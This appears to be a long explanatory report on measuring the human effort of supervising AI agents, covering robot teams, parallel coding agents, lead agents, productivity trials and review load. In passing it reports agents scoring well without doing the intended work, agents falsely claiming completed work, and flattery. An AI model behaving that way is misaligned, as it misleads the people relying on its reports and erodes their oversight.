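### Twenty-four robots and two people

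In *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (Lewis, Lee and colleagues, 2011), two people supervised 24 search robots, either 12 each or all 24 together. In some teams the people chose the robots' routes, and in others the robots planned their own. Automated planning improved the results, but there were signs that it weakened people's awareness of the situation.

Wang, Lewis and Chien, in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, give the details for the 30 teams that shared all 24 robots. When a robot had planned a route, it sent the route to some nearby robots so that they could avoid collisions and search elsewhere. These are the averages for a 25-minute search:

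| | People planned the routes | Robots planned the routes |
|---|---|---|
| Victims found | 12.3 | 15.9 |
| Area searched (square metres) | 639 | 730 |
| Victims that left a camera's view unmarked | 43 | 70 |
| Seconds between selecting a robot and marking a victim | 19 | 31 |

All four differences were significant. The number of victims found per square metre hardly differed, so the gain came from covering more ground. People who had to plan the routes could not keep up. On average, between 9 and 12 of their 24 robots (the paper gives two figures) received either no destination or just one set of waypoints. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people who planned routes for 12 robots were at or over their limit, while those who only had to search found twice as many victims and reported a much lower workload.

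The last two rows of the table suggest weaker awareness. When people selected a robot that had planned its own route, they took longer to work out where it was and mark what it saw. They also missed more of the victims that appeared on camera, though perhaps only because the robots never stopped moving and showed them more pictures. They marked the victims' positions more accurately than people who planned the routes, which is hard to explain if they had lost track of the robots. The misses would still be a reason for caution in a search where any miss could be fatal, such as mine clearance.

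Sharing robots also created coordination work between the two people. When they shared all 24, they later deleted nearly half of the marks they had put on the map, compared with about 16 percent when each had 12 robots. A company in which two employees supervise the same software agents might see similar confusion, and should count the time both spend sorting it out.

### Several coding agents at once

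Software developers now face a similar problem. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at their own research organisation who regularly ran several coding agents at once. On average, they did about 45 percent of their coding this way, most often with three agents. They mainly started a second agent because they were waiting for the first. This fills the short waits described earlier but leaves them with two agents to track.

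All 14 developers described extra work in coordinating and monitoring the agents. Eleven reduced it by dividing the code or the tasks so that the agents would not touch each other's work. One developer who had let agents overlap found that reconciling their changes took longer than doing the jobs one after another. The developers most consistently missed the two signals that needed an immediate response, errors and requests for clarification, and sometimes came back to find an agent stuck on a question.

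Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, which works with a developer's usual agents. Before work starts, it identifies tasks that change the same file or need another task's result, and suggests which can run together. During the work, it shows each agent's state and highlights questions, errors and finished jobs. The agents do not talk to each other, but the tool arranges the work so that they rarely need to. The person still starts each new round of tasks.

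Sixteen developers, most of them new to running agents in parallel, each did two 20-minute sessions, one with ParallelPilot and one with GitHub Copilot alone. Each session had six tickets (requests for changes to an app). Two tickets required changes to the same file, and one ticket depended on another.

| Average per session | Copilot alone | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
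| Minutes spent | 16.3 | 13.8 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Disruption from switching between agents (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Feeling of control (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.3 |

All the differences were significant except the last, though the difference in minutes was borderline after correction for multiple tests. This evidence about the person's effort is unusually direct because it includes time as well as ratings. Dividing the minutes by the tickets gives 3.9 minutes per ticket without the tool and 2.4 with it, or 38 percent less.

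However, the sessions did not include code review or merging. If checking a ticket takes 10 minutes either way, the totals become 13.9 and 12.4 minutes, and the saving shrinks to 11 percent. It could disappear if developers have to check more carefully because they know less about what the agents did. Four participants found the work easier to verify with ParallelPilot, three found it easier without, and nine saw no difference.

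It is also unclear how much of the benefit required the tool. Of the eight people who used ParallelPilot before working without it, six said they still applied its ideas, for instance by asking the agent which tasks would change the same files. A developer can do this with any coding agent. Long and colleagues tested the planning, logging and status display together, so they can't tell which helped most.

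The lack of a clear gain in control may have the same cause as the slower marking with 24 robots. Some participants said that checking the agents one by one had refreshed their memory of what each was doing. They did this less with the tool, which one participant described as "giving up my internal representation". Participants noticed sooner that an agent needed help, but did not feel better able to redirect it.

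#### Why time per task is hard to measure

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, concluded that its latest experiment on how much AI speeds up developers gave an unreliable signal, partly because it could not reliably measure the time per task for people who run several agents at once. If a developer spends an hour supervising three tasks, counting the whole hour for each triples the total time. If one task took most of her attention, splitting the hour equally hides that. Timing the whole batch avoids both errors.

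METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined 5,305 transcripts from seven of its staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time people actually spent. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, and running more agents at once may have contributed to the larger ones. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound and thinks the true productivity gain was substantially lower. People may also run more agents when their tasks need little supervision, in which case the larger savings would partly reflect easier work.

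### Lead agents

A lead agent, or orchestrator, divides a job among other agents, collects their results and communicates with the person. In the bookkeeper's case, it would pass on the news about the supplier's name and write the 4-minute report. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, found this arrangement in most of the systems examined. It also found that lead agents mostly had others explore a codebase in parallel and seldom had them write code that way. Anthropic cautioned in 2025 that coding offers fewer independent tasks than research, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time.

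When lead agents do hand out parallel work, they can use the same tactic as the developers. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes agents translating mathematics into a form that a computer can check. The lead agent gave three to five others separate sets of files, then merged their changes and checked the combined result. Nobody had instructed it to work this way. If the bookkeeper's agents can divide the accounts as cleanly, they need to communicate less, whoever assigns the work.

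#### What researchers have measured about the agents

Most of the evidence on lead agents and agent teams concerns how well they do the job. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 very hard mathematical problems. Agents working independently solved 35 percent, a team of four solved 57 percent, and a team whose work moved through set phases solved 78 percent. Teams often settled too early on one idea, so the phased system had agents explore alternatives and check each promising answer. In another test, ten agents did better as one group on some tasks and as separate teams on others, with a difference of up to 13 points.

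A lead agent also helps more when a single agent is doing badly. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested agents that answer questions about data. The four largest accuracy gains from adding a lead agent were 37 to 47 points, all with GPT-5.5. On three of those four tests, GPT-5.5 working alone answered at least 89 percent of the questions without using any tool to look at the data. Forcing the single agent to investigate, or to make as many calls as the team, recovered only 7 to 37 percent of the gain, so extra effort explains only part of it. Anyone considering a lead agent should still first check whether the existing agent investigates before it answers.

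In *Self-Manager*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes research reports, using a main thread to create and manage several parallel threads. On every measure of a standard test, its reports scored higher than those of agents that worked one step at a time.

None of these results include the time people spent working with the agents. Better answers should need less repair, but a team of agents may also produce more material to check. If a team gets 78 percent of its problems right, someone still has to find the 22 percent it got wrong, unless a program can check the answers, as it can for some mathematics.

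#### What is known about the person

Evidence on the effort of working with a lead agent comes mostly from personal accounts. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) describes running a small software company alone. He used to work with several agents at once and was the only link between them, copying bug reports from one to another and trying to remember which agent was changing which part of the code. He then gave each product or area a lead agent, which starts other agents, follows up with them and collects their questions for him. Another agent above the leads sends him a single summary each morning.

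Groth's main product had 363 commits, or saved sets of changes, between January and early September 2026, and 2,028 in two weeks that autumn. The commits are not comparable in size, because he had previously worked for a day or more before committing. He also moved to a stronger model partway through and attributes much of the increase to it. With the first version, he still often went into the individual agents' conversations.

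Groth counts commits and merged changes but not his own hours, and he considers himself the bottleneck. Another of his products had 662 merged changes in five days, or about 132 a day. Reading each for 2 minutes would take 4.4 hours a day, and he has several products. In his system, a fresh agent reviews the changes. The time he saves therefore depends on how reliably agents check one another, as well as on the messages he no longer has to relay between them.

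*One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) is a case study of a developer in an established company who worked with four agents and took over work that four roles would normally share. It argues that this succeeds only if the agents absorb enough routine work to make up for the developer's constant switching between roles. The case was consistent with that prediction, but a single case can't show how often the work saved outweighs the switching.

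Research work may be harder to supervise because it's often unclear what the finished result should look like. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* reports that its author and others already have trouble managing even a handful of research agents, and don't notice when the agents find ways to score well without doing the intended work. Long and colleagues also cite a six-week trial of three research agents that left users with more information than they could manage. A lead agent would give these people less to read, but could also make the agents' shortcuts harder to see.

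A lead agent that reads only the other agents' reports will pass on their mistakes, since language models tend to accept a confident closing message as evidence of success. In the invented example, agents that inform each other save the bookkeeper 20 minutes in every half hour (36 − 16). Suppose that in one half hour out of ten, the lead agent fails to pass on a message such as the supplier's new name, and the resulting error takes her 90 minutes to repair. Repairs then take an average of 9 minutes per half hour, which reduces the saving to 11 minutes. If the failure happens in one half hour out of four, repairs average 22.5 minutes, which is more than the 20 minutes saved.

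She would also be slower to notice the error, because she no longer sees the messages. The agents could keep them in a file for her to open when a figure looks wrong. Reading all 12 messages every half hour, at a minute each, would raise her total from 16 minutes to 28. It makes more sense to read only the ones about the tax return, where a mistake would take the longest to fix.

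## Testing whether a saving is real

The bookkeeper's final total of 48 minutes rests on invented figures. To find out what an agent really saves, her firm would have to run a test, and a careless test can show a saving that does not exist. Suppose the firm does the month-end job for 100 clients and is deciding whether to pay extra for an agent that reports its state and asks questions. It could divide the clients at random into three groups, with these results:

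| How the bookkeepers work | Minutes per client |
|---|---|
| By hand | 120 |
| Agent that agrees on the goal, with reports and questions switched off | 65 |
| The same agent, with reports and questions switched on | 48 |

The reports and questions save 17 minutes, the difference between the second and third groups. The whole agent saves 72 minutes, the difference between the first and third groups. A seller could truthfully advertise the 72-minute saving, even though the reports and questions account for only 17 minutes of it.

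### Changing one thing at a time

The second and third groups should differ only in the feature under test. Wang and Lewis could not tell how much their robots gained from cooperating, because the cooperating robots could also plan their own paths. The same problem arises in software when a new feature is released together with a newer model. The firm should also assign clients to groups at random, because a bookkeeper who picks them herself will probably give the agent the tidy ones.

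Estimating how long work would have taken by hand, instead of timing a group that does it by hand, can overstate the time saved. Epoch AI, a research group, used language models to estimate how long engineers would have needed, without AI, to produce the work they had done with it. It treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. Similarly, an agent that draws a chart for every client does not save an hour per chart if nobody would have spent that hour drawing it by hand.

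METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent thought AI made their tasks three times as fast. But when METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR thinks people had partly moved to tasks that AI makes easy but that matter less.

The test also needs enough jobs. If the time for a job typically varies by *s* minutes (the standard deviation) and the true difference between two versions is *d* minutes, each version needs about

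16 × (*s* / *d*)²

jobs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level of 5 percent. With *s* at 15 minutes and *d* at 17, that is about 13 clients per group, which the firm can easily manage. The block game described earlier was much harder. If its times varied by 160 seconds and a duplicated errand added 30, detecting the delay would take about 455 runs of each version, and the researchers had 24. Each person in that experiment played every version, which reduces the number somewhat, but not to 24 unless most of the variation came from differences between people.

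### Counting everyone's minutes

A senior accountant at the firm signs off each client's accounts. Say this takes him 10 minutes when a bookkeeper has matched the payments by hand and 15 when the agent has done it without reports. With reports it takes him 25, because the bookkeeper looks at fewer payments herself and can answer fewer of his questions. Adding his time brings the totals to 130, 80 and 73 minutes. The agent's reports and questions now save 7 minutes instead of 17, and the firm would need about 74 clients per group to detect the 7-minute saving.

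*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company where this kind of shift happened on a large scale. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which a colleague usually reviews before it joins the main code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

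The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Over the same time the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The company kept up mainly by giving more of the reviewing to software:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
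|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

He and colleagues say the load per reviewer doubled. They appear to have divided all pull requests, including those no person looked at, by the number of reviewers. Excluding those, each reviewer probably handled about 1.6 times as many as before (3.1 × 0.68 / 0.89 / 1.5). The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

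The company's chosen metric, merged pull requests per engineer, showed the extra output but not the change in reviewing. It is less clear whether that change did harm. Developers reversed merged changes no more often than before, but He and colleagues point out that this measure misses defects that surface later. Nobody logged hours, so the total human effort per change could have risen or fallen. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and did more of their work outside office hours, so they did not take the gain as free time.

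Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People consistently reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, but the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so a few prolific contributors probably caused it. The review rate was lowest for "fleet operators", the paper's term for the group whose work shows the most automation. Their rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, to below 30 percent later. Testing an agent with one careful developer would miss most of this reduction in review.

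### Measuring quality and workload together

If a firm measures only effort, the agent that people check least will look best. In *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, Mullins and Fiore (2025) analysed 28 US Army soldiers in simulated combat, where both effort and performance mattered. The soldiers formed two teams of 14, each with two squads of seven. Each squad operated one crewed vehicle and two robotic ones, with three drivers, three gunners and a commander.

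Each team carried out ten missions over five days. In half of them, the soldiers had a decision aid that cued them when it might help to switch tasks or to call a named play. They could then use another tool to hand tasks to each other, so that someone driving a robotic vehicle could become a lookout for another vehicle. After each mission, every soldier filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. Mullins and Fiore left out its question about how well the person had done, since they measured performance separately by how quickly the team finished. They combined the two into one score, standardising each as Imai and colleagues did for conversations:

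cognitive efficiency = z(performance) − z(workload)

If a team finishes a mission one standard deviation faster than average and a soldier's workload is half a standard deviation above average, that soldier's score is 0.5. By this measure, a higher workload is acceptable if it improves the result enough.

Scores were significantly higher with the decision aid. One team improved from −0.70 to 0.00 and the other from −0.27 to −0.07. Members of the first team knew each other less well, and Mullins and Fiore suggest that the aid made up for that. Drivers and gunners benefited by similar amounts, but commanders gained much less, perhaps because they still had to judge the suggestions before passing them on. Averaging over the whole team would have hidden this difference, although it is based on only four commanders.

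All 14 soldiers in a team shared the same mission time, so the study has 20 measurements of performance, not 280. The analysis accounted for repeated answers from the same person but apparently not for the shared times, so it probably overstates how certain the result is. The study also tested the cues and the tool for handing over tasks together, so either could have produced the gain.

A combined score can also hide what changed. The published results don't show whether the aid made missions faster, less demanding, or both. A calmer month-end and a quicker one would be worth different amounts to the bookkeepers' firm, so it should report time, workload and errors separately before combining any of them. Someone who doesn't know which method each bookkeeper used should also check a sample of the accounts for errors.

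### Checking impressions against the clock

The bookkeepers could be wrong about whether the agent saves them time, so asking them is risky, though it would be much easier. In early 2025, METR ran a trial that randomly determined whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use it, but thought it had made them roughly 20 percent faster.

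The AI tools in that trial are long out of date, so the 19 percent figure is now a historical result. The gap between what the developers believed and what the trial measured may still matter, but the trial had only 16 developers, and METR knows of no other study that compared survey and experimental results for the same people on the same measure.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took about 18 percent less time for the returning developers and 4 percent less for the new ones. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a separate analysis of the data, estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on the tasks developers had expected to go much faster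 with AI. People may therefore be better at guessing which tasks an agent helps with than at guessing how much it helps.

METR thinks the true speedup was larger than its figures show, because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so the keenest users stayed away. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who took part said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* describes a participant in the first trial who had also held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. He thought it would be a mistake to go on citing that trial's result three months later.

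METR is considering several remedies. It could pay more for shorter, more intensive sessions. It could give everyone a fixed set of tasks, which prevents people from holding any back but makes the work less like their own. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which removes the choice of tasks but would discourage even more people from taking part and makes a real effect harder to detect.

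The bookkeepers' firm has an easier problem if it mainly wants to test the reports and questions. Nobody has to give up the agent, so people have less reason to refuse or hold work back. Only the group that works by hand poses this difficulty, and the firm may already have records of how long the job took before it had an agent. Those records are a poorer comparison than a randomly chosen group from the same month, but better than none.

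Surveys can still help if people treat the answers with caution. In METR's survey, its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap. Seven respondents said on at least two questions that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR could see public results for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

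### Running the test for long enough

Most of the experiments described so far lasted minutes. People used Sidekick for eight minutes at a time, the agent that acted as manager for 15, and ParallelPilot for 20. These sessions were too short for people to learn how to use an agent well, to tire of supervising it, or to lose skills they no longer practise.

Learning could make a short test too pessimistic. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they first used AI, and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level at the amount of use recorded by April 2026. He and colleagues think this helps explain why short studies disagree. However, the rise may have depended more on use than on time, since average output changed little between three months (1.32 times its earlier level), six months (1.27) and nine months (1.41). Developers who used AI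 most produced about three times as much as before, and those who used it least gained nothing, but it is unclear whether heavy use raised output or more productive developers used AI more.

A long test has to separate the agent's effect from everything else that changes over the months. One way is to have people start at different times, then compare the change among those who have started with the change among those who have not. Suppose one group of bookkeepers gets the reports and questions in March, and their time per client falls from 65 minutes to 48. Another group, due to get them in June, falls from 65 to 58 over the same period because March was an easy month. The features then saved 17 − 7 = 10 minutes. He et al. used this method and found that output per developer rose 2.09-fold in total, but only about 1.5-fold after they subtracted the change shared by everyone. The rest could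 also be due to AI, through better models or automated reviewers that reached everybody at once, but the data aren't enough to tell how much.

The developers chose when to start using AI, and those who started early were already far more productive than their colleagues. A firm can avoid this problem by assigning starting dates at random. It should also expect the comparison group to shrink, since only 36 developers in the study were still working without AI by the time of the last model release.

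A short test could overstate a saving if reviewers tire over time. The growth in approvals without comment at this company may be an early sign of tiredness, though reviewers may instead have been relying sensibly on the automated reviews. Loss of skill, which Mitchell and colleagues warn about, would take longer to show. In Anthropic's earlier study of its own staff, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, engineers reported that they could take on work outside their field but were losing depth in their own because they practiced it less. One said that when output is so easy to produce, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something."

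These are again people's impressions, which the firm could test directly. Each bookkeeper would match one client's payments by hand before getting the agent and another client's a year later, and someone would count her errors both times. Colleagues who never had the agent would do the same, which would show whether the second set was harder. If only the bookkeepers with the agent got worse, the firm would have to weigh the minutes they saved against slower or poorer work on days when the agent fails.

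### Simulated users

A year-long test with real people is expensive, so researchers often have a language model play the user. Li and colleagues did this to measure the value of clarifying questions, and Zou and colleagues did it to test what happens when users change their minds. A simulated user can try thousands of jobs overnight and give two agents exactly the same request.

Simulated users are a poor measure of human effort because they have no other work to get back to and never approve something just to be done with it. In Shao and colleagues' tests, simulated users with a limited number of steps often ended up without a travel plan, while real users always got one by working around the agent's failures. The simulation made the agent look less useful than it was and could not show how hard people worked to get a result.

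A firm should check a simulated user against a small group of real people before relying on it. Suppose 20 bookkeepers and a simulated bookkeeper each do the same jobs with two agents, one that asks twenty questions and one that asks five. The firm should first see whether the real and simulated users rank the agents in the same order on errors, then time the real people's answers, including the time they need to get back to work. If each question takes them 5 minutes, the first agent takes up 75 more minutes than the second, a difference the simulation would not measure. The firm can then use the simulation to compare many versions of an agent on accuracy, and use the real people's times to estimate how long the questions take. It needs to repeat the check when the agent changes, since people may respond differently to questions asked in a new way.

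Little research exists to check such simulations against. Mittal and colleagues looked for papers, benchmarks and workshops on how agents fail people. Only 20 of the 214 they found concerned an agent that acts for a user and is judged by what that user expected.

### What everyday work shows

Firms and researchers have also collected a lot of data from ordinary work, where nobody controls what people do, but none of the four largest sources isolates the effect of a collaborative capability.

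#### Failures people forget

Mittal and colleagues' study of failures is mainly useful for deciding what a test should look for. They first asked 73 experienced users to describe, without prompting, a time when an agent let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure, and together they covered 14 of the study's 23 kinds. When the same people read short scenarios, each of the 23 kinds was familiar to at least one of them from experience. Of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery, 13 had met it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A firm that asks its staff at the end of the month what went wrong will get a short, unrepresentative list. It should log problems as they happen or prompt staff with examples.

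People's ratings were also a poor guide to how much work a failure caused. One developer threw away an agent's unrequested changes and redid the job himself, but rated the failure as only slightly serious. He also started checking every change before accepting it, which takes some time on every later job. Unnecessary questions were among the failures rated least serious. Each one may well be minor, but rating a single incident doesn't capture the total time lost when there are many in a morning.

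#### Hours spent minding AI

The best-known figures on the effort of supervising AI come from the Work AI Index, a survey of 6,000 office workers in the United States, Britain and Australia. Glean, which sells workplace AI tools, published it in June 2026 through its research institute, with researchers from several universities. *Botsitting*, by rawveg, reports that the workers said AI saved them 11 hours a week and that they spent 6.4 hours a week giving it context, supervising its output, debugging its mistakes and cleaning up afterwards.

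These four activities are close to the instructing, watching, checking and repairing that make up most of coordination cost. *Botsitting* subtracts the 6.4 hours of supervision from the 11 hours workers said they saved, which leaves a gain of 4.6 hours. That is right only if the workers had not already allowed for supervision when they said 11. If they had, AI saved 17.4 hours before supervision, and the real gain is 11. Both figures are also impressions. If workers had not already subtracted the supervision and overestimated their savings by 4.6 hours, they saved no time.

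The survey is still more informative than the usual dashboards, which count how often people use a tool. In an example from *Botsitting*, a job that took twenty minutes by hand now takes five minutes to generate and fifteen to check. A dashboard would record five minutes, but the person has spent about as long as before unless she did something else while the tool ran.

#### Agents that manage agents

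In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, published by the company, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 the agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. They concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical staff half the working week.

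Employees responded with what the report calls "meta-work", such as managing other agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output. *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)* (Neely, 2026) summarises the report as finding that the share of agent sessions spent on meta-work rose from 10 to 22 percent in six months. This figure measures agents' sessions rather than people's time, and in many of those sessions an agent may be supervising on a person's behalf. The rise could mean that agents need more supervision, or that employees have found a way to delegate some of it to agents. The first would mean more human effort and the second would mean less.

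The report's other striking number has the same weakness. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that agents spend about 80 percent of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes it as 80 percent of the delays, which is a different quantity. Either way, the number measures the agents' waiting, not the person's work. Neely notes that when an agent is left open overnight, its owner's sleep counts as a delay. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

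The company's output did rise. The researchers compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and adopters added much more code afterwards. Code written by agents was no more likely to be deleted or reversed later than code written by people. But the researchers acknowledge that engineers did not adopt agents at random times, and more code does not necessarily mean less effort. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher there achieves. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

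#### Using the evidence anyway

All four sources compare people who use AI with their earlier selves, with colleagues or with what they imagine work would be like without it. Each would need something more before it could show what a single capability does:

| Evidence | What it compares | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mittal and colleagues | Kinds of failure that users report or recognise | Minutes lost to each failure, with the capability on and off |
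| Work AI Index | Hours people think AI saves them and takes from them | Timed work, and people whose tools lack the capability |
| Wilmers and colleagues | One company as agents spread through it | People's time in place of agents' sessions, and starting dates set by chance |
| He and colleagues | Developers before and after they adopt AI tools | Two versions of one tool, and the hours of authors and reviewers |

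The sources can still help a firm decide what to test and what to record. Supervision seems to take enough time to be worth reducing, even if the true figure is only half of the 6.4 hours. He and colleagues' data are a reason to look for added work among reviewers, who may not use the agent themselves and could easily be left out of a pilot study. Mittal and colleagues' data can help a firm choose which errors to plant in the agent's work. One candidate is a false claim to have done something, which their users rated as both serious and hard to notice. The bookkeepers' firm could have an agent report 200 matched payments when it has matched 197, and see whether the progress display makes anyone more or less likely to find the three unmatched payments.
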